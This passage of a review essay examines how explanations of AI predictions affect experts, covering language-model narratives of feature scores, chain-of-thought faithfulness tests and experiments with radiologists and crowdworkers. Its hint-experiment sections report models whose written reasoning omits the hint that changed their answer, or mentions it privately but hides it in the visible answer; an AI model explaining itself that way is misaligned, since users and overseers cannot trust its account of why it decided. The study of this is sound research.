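When the method finds a conflict or an imperfect match, it stages a debate. One side defends the model's prediction by citing the best precedent, and the other replies with a counterexample or points out where the new case is weaker. Peters and colleagues illustrate this with a model that classifies violent incidents as terrorism or not. The precedent had five casualties and a simple weapon. The new incident has ten casualties, which favours classifying it as terrorism, but a sophisticated weapon, which in their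 example counts against it. The defender can answer that the additional casualties compensate for the weapon.

In the basic version, the defender may claim that something compensates without saying what, so the defender can always win and the method can justify any prediction. Patient 1 could justify a prediction of sepsis for the new patient, and patient 2 could justify the opposite prediction. Because a justification would exist either way, a doctor learns nothing from it about whether the prediction is right.

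Peters and colleagues add a way to base compensation on explicit domain knowledge, for example that four or more casualties outweigh the type of weapon. A program proposes such rules from the data, which gives experts something definite to debate or change. If developers also ruled out empty claims of compensation, some predictions would have no valid defence, and the system could flag those for closer examination.

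## Written explanations from language models

Experts have to interpret a bar chart, a heat map or a similar past case themselves. Language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can instead write the explanation in sentences. In some systems, another model makes the prediction and the language model only puts that model's feature scores into prose. In others, the language model makes the diagnosis itself and writes out its reasoning. The two kinds of text can look alike, but only the first comes with feature scores that a developer can check it against.

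### Putting scores into prose

In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) describe the usual procedure. A program gives the language model a short table of the features with the largest SHAP scores, along with each feature's value in this case, its average value and a description. The language model is told to write a short account of which features mattered most and in which direction, and to suggest why. In one example, the model being explained gives a football team a 55% chance of having the man of the match. According to the written account, the team's two goals raised the chance and its low number of shots reduced it.

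For the invented sepsis patient, a written explanation might read: "The alarm sounded mainly because lactate was raised, which suggests that the tissues are short of oxygen." The first half comes from the scores, but the second half comes from the language model's general medical knowledge and does not describe the formula. The second half looks like the justification that MYCIN could not give for its rules, but the language model will generate one whether or not the sepsis model uses lactate sensibly.

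Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues check a text by having another language model extract the order, direction and value of each feature mentioned, then comparing these with the original table. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) turns any mismatches into feedback for correcting the text. The comparison catches a misreported score but not a bad medical reason, because the table contains no medical reasons.

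In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) used this kind of check on explanations of 400 unfavourable decisions about credit, employment and education. Each explanation had to cover three features.

| Language model | Values correct (%) | Direction correct (%) | Order correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 92.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 94.4 | 90.6 |
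| Mistral Large | 95.0 | 89.7 | 80.5 |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9 | 76.2 | 72.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5 | 71.2 | 72.5 |

Better models make fewer errors, so the problem may shrink. But the pattern of errors matters to anyone using the text to question a prediction, because in 86% of the errors of direction, the text presented a feature that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the bad outcome. Van den Bulck and colleagues call these statements plausible falsehoods. For example, in a model that predicted which employees would leave, having only one to five years of work experience lowered the predicted risk of leaving. GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, with the explanation that more experience goes with stability and commitment.

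That is a sensible belief about employees, but the model did not work that way. Experts can learn the most from surprising attribution scores, because these may expose a fault in the model or a fact about the case. A weaker language model is most likely to "correct" those same scores. The medically corrected insulin explanations from He and colleagues carried a similar risk.

Some of the texts also contained invented facts. Two of the language models justified predictions of failure even when all three main features pointed towards the student passing. Their explanations told students who had never failed a class that their record showed past difficulties.

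Professionals seem to like written explanations. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a working system for detecting money mules, people whose bank accounts criminals use to move stolen money. Its analysts found SHAP charts slow to interpret, and reported forming a first hypothesis faster with written summaries, such as one describing a sudden jump in incoming money. These are expert users doing their real job, which is rare in this literature, but a first hypothesis formed faster can still be wrong.

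*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether prose adds anything to the SHAP scores it describes. The readers were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which judged forecasts of a household's electricity use. They estimated the size of the forecast's error correctly 41.7% of the time when given the SHAP scores and the forecasting model's accuracy figures, and 39.2% of the time when also given the prose. Prose did not improve accuracy on any of the four other tasks either. Language models have no trouble reading a table of numbers, so this is weak evidence about human analysts who find such tables hard to read.

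### Reasoning step by step

When a language model makes the prediction itself, the usual explanation is a chain of thought, a step-by-step rationale that the model writes along with its answer. Given the sepsis patient's notes, it might write that the fever suggests infection, that low blood pressure and raised lactate fit either sepsis or heavy bleeding, that the blood count is stable, and that sepsis is therefore more likely. This rationale compares one diagnosis with another, which a list of scores does not do.

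*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes chains of thought, which come before the prediction, from other free-text explanations. The order matters because a language model writes one small piece of text at a time and computes each piece from everything before it, so a chain of thought becomes part of the input to the answer and can change it.

A language model's answer doesn't have to depend on the reasoning steps it writes out first. The patient's notes are still part of the input, and so is anything else the doctor typed, such as "I think this is sepsis". The answer may depend on that remark regardless of what the steps contain. The steps are also output, and nothing in the way the model produces them guarantees that they describe the computation behind the answer.

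### Hints that the explanation leaves out

In the most common test of faithfulness, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint presumably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint. In 2025, Anthropic found that its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in only 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

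*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The share of explanations that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not reliably more faithful. Models acknowledged the hint in 79.4% of cases when it was presented as coming from a stolen answer key, 53.9% when it was presented as a professor's opinion, and 35.5% when it was presented as the model's own earlier answer.

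These figures depend heavily on what counts as acknowledging a hint. For the professor's opinion, a method that mostly searched for key phrases gave 97.3%, while asking another language model whether the reasoning depended on the hint gave 53.9%. So the explanations nearly always mentioned the professor but often did not present the opinion as the reason for the answer. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, almost twice its earlier figure, partly because Young's hints were more explicit. The percentages are better read as evidence that omissions are common than as a fixed property of each model.

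Many recent models write a long private chain of thought, then a shorter answer with its own explanation. The explanation users see may leave out influences that the private reasoning mentions. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a model gave the wrong answer that a hint suggested. In 55.4% of them, the private reasoning contained words related to the hint and the visible answer did not. The gap was largest for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which used such words in 93% of its private reasoning and in none of its answers.

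The professor's opinion is probably the most relevant hint for medicine, since doctors often include their own suspicion when they ask for advice. If that suspicion sways the model but the model cites only the symptoms in its explanation, the doctor's own guess will look like an independent second opinion.

### Tests on medical questions

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Without hints, the models answered 86% to 92% of them correctly. When the prompt included a hint stating that a particular wrong option was correct, they chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and the other two models' explanations almost never did. The hint was blunter than anything a doctor would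 type, and a model might reasonably treat it as an instruction, but the explanations should still have mentioned it.

Afolabi and colleagues also took each step of the model's reasoning, blanked out the corresponding part of the question and asked again. The answer changed for only about 10% of the steps. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) ran a similar test with six other models and 150 questions. Removing a clinical concept that a model had cited changed its answer 23.3% of the time.

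A low percentage is weaker evidence that the stated reasons were made up afterwards than both studies take it to be, because a reason can count towards a prediction without being necessary for it. The sepsis alarm's formula counts fever, but the alarm still sounds without it, so a faithful list of the formula's three reasons would fail the test for one of them. Most diagnoses in an exam question have several findings in their favour, so a faithful explanation could easily score much lower.

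Bolla and colleagues found that the concepts a model cited mattered more often when its answer was wrong (39.8%) than when it was right (21.2%), which they call the correctness paradox. This is probably because a model that is unsure between two diagnoses will switch when almost anything is removed, and is also more likely to be wrong. Bolla and colleagues instead suggest that models reach right answers by shortcuts and rationalise them later.

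Overall accuracy fell by 1 to 5 points when Afolabi and colleagues removed steps, although they claim that doing so helped more often than it hurt. They compared the share of wrong answers that became right with the share of right answers that became wrong, and there were far more right answers to begin with.

The hint experiments are therefore the better evidence of unfaithfulness. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in how researchers evaluate clinical reasoning, and finds no clinical study that compares a model's internal computations with its written reasons.

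An unfaithful chain of thought could still help a doctor. A radiologist can check a claim about the patient, such as "the lesion contains fluid", on the scan, whether or not it influenced the model's prediction. Only an experiment can show whether radiologists check such claims.

### Radiologists with GPT-4

The most relevant study is *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). In it, 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience each diagnosed the same 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge. Each case had a few sentences about the patient and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed their diagnosis instead of choosing from a list.

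Spitzer and colleagues randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One had no AI support. The others saw GPT-4's output as a short answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with a brief justification for each, or a diagnosis with a chain of thought. The short answers averaged 63 words and sometimes included a brief reason, so they were slightly more than a prediction alone. The experimenters left GPT-4's mistakes in.

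| Support | Radiologists | GPT-4's own accuracy (%) | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no support (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | | |
| Short answer | 24 | 75 | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Five diagnoses | 30 | 65 for the first, 80 for all five | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Chain of thought | 23 | 80 | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |

The chain of thought also beat the short answer by 7.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2) and the list by 9.7 points (3.2 to 16.3). These are large effects for an explanation tested on experts, since the dermatologists who saw named signs of melanoma gained at most 2.8 points.

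The list's failure is surprising because doctors learn to compare several diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete and discourages doctors from thinking of others. But in three cases the correct diagnosis was second on the list, so the radiologists didn't need to think of it themselves.

The next table gives the percentage of answers that matched GPT-4's diagnosis. For the list, this means the first diagnosis.

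| GPT-4's diagnosis | GPT-4's explanation | Short answer | Five diagnoses | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 90.1 | 87.7 | 90.8 |
| Right | Wrong | 81.2 | 75.0 | 94.0 |
| Wrong | Right | 25.0 | 63.3 | No such cases |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30.6 | 80.0 | 30.4 |

In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who saw a model's chain of thought followed far fewer wrong diagnoses than those who saw the list, but not fewer than those who saw the short answer. They followed wrong advice 30.4% of the time, against 25.0% to 30.6% with the short answer. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians "identify and correct potential errors" in the model's predictions, but only the comparison with the list supports this.

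### Where the 7.2 points came from

GPT-4 got 16 of 20 cases right when it wrote a chain of thought, compared with 15 when it did not. The extra correct case can raise the accuracy of a radiologist who follows the advice by up to 5 percentage points.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Every radiologist saw all 20 cases, so the percentages in the second table reveal how many cases lie behind each of them. The 15 correct short answers came with 13 right explanations and two wrong ones. The 16 correct chain-of-thought answers came with eight of each. Averaged over those cases, radiologists agreed with a correct diagnosis 88.9% of the time with the short answer and 92.4% with the chain of thought. Multiplying by the share of cases GPT-4 got right gives the correct answers that came from agreeing with it:

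short answer: 0.75 × 88.9% = 66.7%

chain of thought: 0.80 × 92.4% = 73.9%

The 7.2-point difference accounts for the whole reported advantage. About 4.6 of the points come from GPT-4 solving one more case, and about 2.6 from radiologists agreeing with it more often when it was right. Correct answers on the cases GPT-4 got wrong must have added about the same to both groups' totals.

Half of the correct chain-of-thought diagnoses came with a faulty explanation, and radiologists accepted these slightly more often than the ones with a sound explanation. Radiologists who checked the steps and relied on them would probably have done the opposite. The cases with faulty explanations may have been easier, or the radiologists may have recognised the diagnosis once they saw its name and paid little attention to the explanation.

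In one of their own checks, Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. Judging from the percentages, there were eight such cases. Radiologists were right on 78% of them without support, 90% with the short answer, 94% with the chain of thought and 96% with the list. The chain of thought had no significant advantage, but a real advantage would be hard to detect with so few cases and such high scores.

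A regression that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct also supports their conclusion, since the chain of thought still beat the short answer (p = 0.016). But faulty explanations were much more common in the chain-of-thought format, so adjusting for them partly removes a feature of the format being tested. When the regression adjusted for the radiologists' experience and skills instead, the advantage over the short answer was significant only at the 10% level.

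These findings give a good practical reason to ask GPT-4 to reason before it answers, but they are much weaker evidence that reading its reasoning made the radiologists reason better.

GPT-4 alone was also more accurate than any of the four groups, so the chain-of-thought group must have scored below 80%, and 73.9 points of its score came from agreeing with correct diagnoses. When GPT-4 was wrong, doctors in this group rejected its diagnosis about 70% of the time, but fewer than a third of their answers can have been right. Rejecting a wrong diagnosis only helps the patient if the doctor then finds a better one or orders another test.

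### What a stronger model would change

The experiment used a version of GPT-4 from February 2024, and current models are much stronger. The table shows how many diagnoses radiologists would reject in every 100 cases if a newer model were right on 95% of such cases and they treated its advice exactly as the chain-of-thought group did.

| Model's accuracy | Right diagnoses rejected | Wrong diagnoses rejected |
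|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6 | 14 |
| 95% | 7 | 3 or 4 |

A radiologist who disagrees with the weaker model is usually right, while one who disagrees with the stronger model is usually wrong. Doctors would no doubt adjust once they knew how good the model was, so the second row is only an illustration. But a stronger model changes what we would want from an explanation. Text that merely persuades people to agree with it would usually raise accuracy, and researchers running an experiment with a few dozen cases could easily mistake this for better reasoning. The remaining errors would be rarer and probably harder to spot.

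A stronger model may also write better explanations. Half of GPT-4's correct diagnoses came with faulty explanations. Radiologists could learn more from reasoning that was usually sound, but this experiment does not show whether they would.

### Explanations written to persuade

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) varied how persuasive the explanations were meant to be. The 320 participants were online workers, not experts. They used a short table of facts to judge either whether a person earned above a certain income or whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right roughly 67% to 76% of the time. A quarter of the participants saw no explanation, and the others saw a neutral, a persuasive or an extremely persuasive one.

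The explanations did not significantly change accuracy (p = 0.44), but participants agreed with the AI significantly more often when they saw the neutral explanation than when they saw the prediction alone. Extreme persuasion was less effective at increasing agreement, perhaps because participants noticed it. It also slowed their decisions.

Accuracy did not rise even though participants agreed more often with an AI that was usually right, apparently because much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions. When participants saw only the prediction, they followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, so they could tell them apart to some extent. Adding explanations narrowed that gap. Marusich and colleagues had not planned this part of the analysis in advance, so it needs repeating. They also compared their explanations with ones from newer models and do not expect the newer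 ones to change the pattern much.

The radiologists' additional agreement with the model was on cases where it was right, perhaps because of their expertise. A radiologist can check a diagnosis against the scan, whereas someone guessing whether an unfamiliar student passed has little to check the argument against. Even a good argument about study time and absences leaves the student's result very uncertain.

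### Explanations beside the evidence

One way to give people something to check an explanation against is to put the source material next to it. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a fact-checking experiment with 208 crowdworkers, again not experts. Each participant saw eight claims, such as that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating as much energy as went into building it. A language model judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research, and could open two documents the model had based it on.

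One group saw an explanation of the verdict. For the windmill claim, the explanation was that the original author had said this only of badly placed windmills, and had added that a well-placed one could generate the energy used to build it in three years or less. Another group saw an explanation of why the model was more or less certain, based on where the documents agreed or conflicted. The remaining group saw only the verdict and the percentage, restated in a sentence.

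| | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a correct verdict (%) | 76.1 | 71.4 | 72.8 |
| Used an incorrect verdict (%) | 39.5 | 32.1 | 35.5 |
| Opened all the documents (%) | 57 | 55 | 83 |

Neither explanation significantly changed how often people used the verdict, whether it was right or wrong, though participants rated the explanations as more helpful than the bare restatement. Participants without an explanation were much more likely to open every document, which suggests that the others treated the explanation partly as a substitute for the evidence.

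Warren and colleagues argue that access to the evidence kept the explanations from causing overreliance. They may be right, but the experiment can't test this because every group had access to the documents. Participants most often named the evidence as a basis for their decisions, in 68% of cases, compared with 52% for the explanation. These figures are self-reported, and people are poor judges of what helped them.

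In their first pilot sessions, Warren and colleagues asked people to decide whether each claim was true, with no time limit. Participants often read the documents and ignored the AI. To get them to pay attention to it, the experimenters had to add a five-minute limit and ask them instead to decide whether to use the AI's verdict.

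## What an explanation can add when the expert already has the case

A program computes a local explanation from the case and the model's prediction. A doctor who can see both already has everything that went into the explanation, so it isn't obvious how it could improve the doctor's reasoning. Guo and colleagues, who reanalysed the experiment on fake hotel reviews, address this mathematically. They treat an explanation as information for a decision and compare the decisions people make with the best ones they could have made.

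### What information is worth

A decision problem consists of the possible actions, the possible states of the world, a score for each combination of action and state, and the probability of each state before any evidence arrives. In one example, a doctor decides whether to order an invasive biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Either way, skipping it scores ε, a fixed number between 0 and 1. The doctor should therefore order a biopsy whenever the probability of disease is above ε.

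Now imagine an ideal reasoner who knows how often every combination of evidence and state occurs, updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule and always picks the best action. With evidence V, this reasoner's expected score is

R(V) = E [ maxₐ E( u(a, s) | V ) ]

where u(a, s) is the score for action a in state s. The inner average is over the states that are still possible, and the outer one is over the evidence that might turn up. With no evidence, the best the reasoner can do is to take the same action every time, which scores R(∅). The value of the information is the difference, R(V) − R(∅). Nobody with the same evidence can average more than R(V).

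Information has value only if it can change the decision. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) defines that value as the average loss from keeping the original action after the evidence arrives. If a doctor orders a biopsy whenever the risk is above 50%, a result that raises the risk from 70% to 95% does not change the decision, however much it adds to the doctor's confidence.

### Nothing new for an ideal reasoner

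Write X for the features of the case, Ŷ for the prediction and Z for the explanation. Guo and colleagues prove that

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

so an ideal reasoner who has the case and the prediction gains nothing from the explanation. The reason is that the explanation is a function of the other two. Given this patient and this score, the program could have produced only one explanation, so seeing it rules nothing out and the probabilities stay where they were. The formal proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, by which processing evidence can never make it more informative. LIME does use random copies of the case, so it can give different explanations for the same patient, but that randomness has nothing to do with the patient's illness and doesn't help either.

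By the same argument, an ideal reasoner doesn't need the prediction, provided they can see all of the model's inputs.

The result depends mainly on assuming that the reasoner knows how cases, predictions and outcomes are related. No doctor knows how often patients with exactly this combination of age, history and test results turn out to have sepsis, so a doctor can learn something new from a similar past case with a confirmed diagnosis. An ideal reasoner would already know how such cases tend to end.

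The proof also assumes that the reasoner has unlimited time and sees everything the explanation draws on. A doctor with a long chart has limited time and may not have opened some of the results the model uses, such as a blood test from an earlier admission. An explanation that mentions the test then gives the doctor a new fact.

The proposition means that anyone who expects an explanation to help should be able to name something the expert doesn't know, hasn't noticed or hasn't worked out. It doesn't show that explanations are useless.

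### Checking the lactate

Suppose a hospital's sepsis alarm is more complicated than the five-term formula, and raised lactate drives many of its alarms. In 30% of those alarms, the lactate has a harmless cause that the clinician could see, such as a recent dose of an asthma drug that raises lactate. Of these patients, 20% have sepsis, compared with 80% of the rest.

A clinician who treats every patient is right in

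0.30 × 20% + 0.70 × 80% = 62%

of cases. Now the screen adds that lactate drove the score. The clinician looks for a harmless cause, withholds treatment where there is one, and is right in

0.30 × 80% + 0.70 × 80% = 80%

of cases. The 18-point gain comes entirely from the patients with a harmless cause, since treatment was already the best choice for the others.

The explanation helps by prompting the clinician to check the medication chart. It is the same for all of these patients, so it can't show which of them has sepsis. A clinician who always checks the chart is right 80% of the time anyway, so the explanation doesn't improve their accuracy, though it might save time by showing which alarms need the check. It doesn't help a clinician who doesn't know that the drug raises lactate.

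In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this last point. People without background knowledge of the task can use an explanation to predict what the model will do, but not to work out what is true of the case or where the model is wrong. In the paper's experiments, participants agreed with the model more often when the experimenters prevented them from using their background knowledge. Guo and colleagues allow one exception, an explanation that directly gives the probability that the prediction is correct.

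They also describe two kinds of imperfect reasoner who can benefit from an explanation. One has an imprecise view of the evidence, like a doctor who skims the chart, and can take in the explanation more quickly than the evidence itself. The other has sound beliefs but chooses erratically, perhaps under time pressure, and can use the explanation to judge whether to follow the prediction.

### Counting the same evidence twice

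Experts can also misuse good advice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for common ways of scoring predictions, the gain from AI advice equals the value of what the AI adds to the expert's information, minus a penalty for using the advice badly. If the penalty exceeds that value, the expert would do better without the AI.

One source of this penalty is double-counting. In one of their examples, a disease affects one person in 1,000, and the doctor and the AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. Given a positive verdict from the doctor and no AI verdict, the chance of disease is 6.5%. If the AI also flags the patient, based on separate evidence, the chance rises to 83.1%. If the AI's verdict only reflects what the doctor already saw in the same X-ray, the chance is still 6.5%, but a doctor who takes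 the AI for an independent second opinion will believe it is 83.1%.

Amin and colleagues do not model explanations, but a good explanation might prevent this mistake. A doctor who learns that the AI relied on the same shadow has a reason not to count it again. In the earlier studies, though, some cardiologists and dermatologists seem to have taken this kind of overlap as confirmation.

### Three values of an explanation

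Guo and colleagues define three values for an explanation: what anyone could gain from it, what a particular expert could gain, and what people actually gain.

The theoretical value is R(X) − R(∅), the most that anybody could gain from the details of the case. For the lactate alarms, it is 18 points. This value is the same for every explanation because it assumes an ideal reasoner, who needs no explanation. If it is small, no explanation is likely to help much, and researchers should choose another task.

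The human-complementary value, R(X) − R(A), is the value of the information in the case that the expert has not yet used. R(X) is the score of an ideal reasoner who sees the case, and R(A) is the score of one who sees only A, the decision the expert makes without the explanation.

The behavioural value is the difference that the explanation makes to people's actual scores. These are its values for four clinicians responding to the lactate alarms:

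| Clinician | Right without explanation (%) | Human-complementary value (points) | Right with explanation (%) | Behavioural value (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never checks for a harmless cause unless told about the lactate | 62 | 18 | 80 | +18 |
| Checks half the time, and four times in five when told | 71 | 9 | 76.4 | +5.4 |
| Checks half the time, but finds the explanation reassuring and stops | 71 | 9 | 62 | −9 |
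| Always checks | 80 | 0 | 80 | 0 |

The reassured clinician resembles the participants in the fact-checking experiment who opened fewer documents when they had an explanation.

The framework limits the final score but not the gain. For example, a confused clinician who treats only the patients with a harmless cause might be right 20% of the time. Correcting the confusion would raise that to 80%. Yet the human-complementary value is zero, because an ideal reasoner could already reverse every decision. This case is extreme, but it means that a low human-complementary value doesn't prove that an expert has nothing to learn.

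The theoretical value also has two parts. The independent part, R(Z) − R(∅), is what an ideal reasoner could learn from the explanation without seeing the case. The contextual part, R(X) − R(Z), is what the case adds to that. For the lactate alarms, the independent part is zero and the contextual part is all 18 points.

An older method of screening explanations comes closer to measuring the independent part. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) train an algorithm on the information that participants in a planned study would see, then test how well it answers the study's questions. This is much cheaper than recruiting people. It can identify explanations that contain the answer, but it could miss one that helps by prompting a clinician to check the medication chart.

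### Information that people leave unused

The human-complementary value relies on the idea that any information people use will eventually show up in their decisions. Guo, Hartline and colleagues applied this idea in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) to an experiment in which people judged whether videos were deepfakes. Of seven features, a flickering face was the one the AI used most fully and people used least.

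*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used the same experiment to estimate that the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information value, and people's unaided decisions about 15%. When people saw the predictions, their decisions still contained only about 30%. An explanation might help to close this sort of gap.

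Guo and colleagues also calculated the three kinds of value for real chest X-rays, but without behavioural data. The state was whether the patient had a heart problem, as determined from blood tests, and ε was 0.5. A doctor who never orders the biopsy therefore scores 0.50. Ideal use of the X-rays would add about 0.12, or roughly a quarter of that score. None of the four explanations came close to adding this much on its own, although similar past X-rays were more informative than LIME or SHAP.

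The human-complementary value was also about 0.12. This would mean that the human decisions contained almost no information about the patient's heart, which is hard to believe of radiologists. The result is also weak because Guo and colleagues inferred these decisions by applying rules to radiology reports written for other purposes, instead of having doctors make them.

A radiologist who looks at the X-ray itself might exceed the 0.12 ceiling, which measures only the value of knowing the image's group. Guo and colleagues sorted the images into groups and treated each group as one piece of evidence because every X-ray is unique, and a program that had seen one outcome for each image would appear to predict perfectly. They recommend showing participants the grouped evidence so that the ceiling holds, but radiologists don't work from grouped evidence in practice.

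### Fake hotel reviews

*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) reports the hotel-review experiment, in which online workers judged whether reviews were genuine or fakes written for pay. The model classified 87% of the reviews correctly.

| What participants saw | Right (%) |
|---|---|
| Review only | 51.1 |
| With the prediction | 61.9 |
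| With the prediction and two similar reviews | 69.7 |
| With the prediction and highlighted words | 72.5 |
| With the prediction and a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6 |

The reanalysis by Guo and colleagues found gains of 10 points from these highlights, 7 from random ones, and 8 (95% confidence interval 4 to 11) from the similar reviews. They say the real highlights came from LIME, but Lai and Tan took them directly from the weights of a linear model, so the highlights were about as faithful as highlights can be.

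They attribute the gains to the room for improvement, since people are hardly better than chance at spotting fake reviews. That is surely part of it. But the agreement figures suggest that participants improved mostly by copying. Those who saw the real highlights followed the model on 78.7% of reviews. Someone who followed it on a random 78.7% and gave the opposite answer on the rest, without reading a word, would be right in

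0.787 × 87% + 0.213 × 13% = 71.2%

of cases. Participants managed 72.5%. Working out which predictions to trust therefore contributed only about one point.

This also explains why random highlights helped. The model was much better than the participants, so anything that made them defer to it more would have raised their scores. A plain statement of the model's accuracy did at least as well as any of the explanations. Even people who were falsely told that the model was only 50% accurate followed it more than people who were told nothing about its accuracy. A positive behavioural value therefore doesn't show that people reasoned better about the case.

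### Reviews of beer and books

The other reanalysed experiment had a harder baseline to beat. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which online workers judged whether reviews of beer and books were positive or negative. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews, which was about as accurate as people were, and participants without explanations saw both its prediction and its confidence.

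On the beer reviews, people were 82% accurate unaided, 89% accurate when they saw the AI's prediction and confidence, and 88% accurate when the AI also highlighted the words behind its prediction. People with the AI did better than either alone, even without an explanation. Highlights chosen by an expert did not help significantly either, which suggests that the quality of the AI's explanations wasn't the problem. Explaining only the predicted answer tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong.

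In the reanalysis, the behavioural values ranged from −2 to +1 points. Guo and colleagues note that the explanations contained almost no information that people's own decisions lacked, and say their framework would have predicted the failure.

This goes further than their theory supports. Their test measures what an ideal reasoner could learn from the explanation and the person's decision, without seeing the case. The test gives zero for a clinician who never checks the lactate, yet the explanation adds 18 points. A low result is a reason for pessimism about explanations meant to reveal the answer, but it is little evidence about explanations that direct attention. They also knew how both experiments had turned out, so a prediction about a new one would be more convincing.

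### Explaining what the expert has missed

If the benefit comes from information the expert hasn't used, an explanation could be designed to point to it. Guo, Wu and colleagues built one called ILIV-SHAP. Ordinary SHAP divides the prediction among the features. ILIV-SHAP divides up the improvement that the prediction could make to a person's decision, over and above what their unaided decision already contains. It uses the same weighted average over sets of features, but with

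v(S) = the expected gain from a prediction based only on the features in S, for an ideal reasoner who already has the person's decision

In a house-price model, the number of fireplaces might greatly change the prediction but get a low ILIV-SHAP score because people already take it into account. To calculate the scores, the developer needs a set of decisions that people made without the AI.

In a test of the method, 421 online participants each estimated the prices of 12 houses, first alone and then with an AI. Participants saw six features of each house, but two, the year of remodelling and a rating of materials, were labelled "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and had rescaled values. One AI model used all six features, and the other used only the four that participants could understand. Noise added to the first model's inputs kept the two about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and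 14.5%.

With the six-feature model, seeing the prediction alone reduced participants' average error by 5.96 percentage points. Adding SHAP scores left the reduction about the same, at 5.88 points. Also highlighting the features with high ILIV-SHAP scores raised it to 6.94 points.

The experiment didn't test random highlights, so it can't rule out the possibility, raised by the hotel-review study, that any highlighting would have worked. The four-feature model offers a partial check. Its highlighted version reduced error by only 5.31 points, less than that model's average of 5.96 across all versions. Highlighting doesn't seem to help when the model has little to add.

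The extra point is modest, and the design guaranteed that the model had information participants lacked. A highlight on "Feature X" also gave them a reason to defer to the model but nothing they could reason about. Doctors can interpret a highlighted lactate value, so they might gain more, but nobody has tested that. They might also gain less, because a doctor who already checks the lactate would have little use for the highlight.

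### Can the expert verify the answer?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a simpler theory, that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. Suppose an AI says that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, people can check this only by solving the maze. If the AI draws the path, anybody can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. People then have to solve only the mazes where the AI's path fails, since an invalid path doesn't prove that there is no way out.

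The explanation has to fit the question. If the AI says which of three exits is nearest and draws only the path to that exit, nobody can check the claim without finding the other two paths. Fok and Weld conjecture that showing the shortest paths to all three exits would help.

A list of important features rarely lets an expert check whether a prediction is correct, because the AI can reach a wrong prediction for plausible reasons or a correct one for bad reasons. Even when the explanation exposes a mistake, the expert still has to solve the problem from scratch. For questions such as whether a defendant will reoffend, no information available at the time could settle the answer.

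Success here means synergy, where people with the AI do better than either people or the AI alone. Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier studies. People achieved synergy in all five tasks where Fok and Weld judge that the explanation allowed verification. They achieved it in only three of the other 24, where the prediction and its confidence were enough without an explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations knowing the results, and the successes include mazes and trivia questions but no medical diagnosis.

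*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) supports the idea that the effort needed to check a prediction affects how much people overrely on it. When the task was harder to do without an explanation, people used the explanations more and relied less on wrong predictions than people who saw only the prediction. Overreliance rose when the explanations were harder to understand and fell when people could earn a larger bonus for a correct answer.

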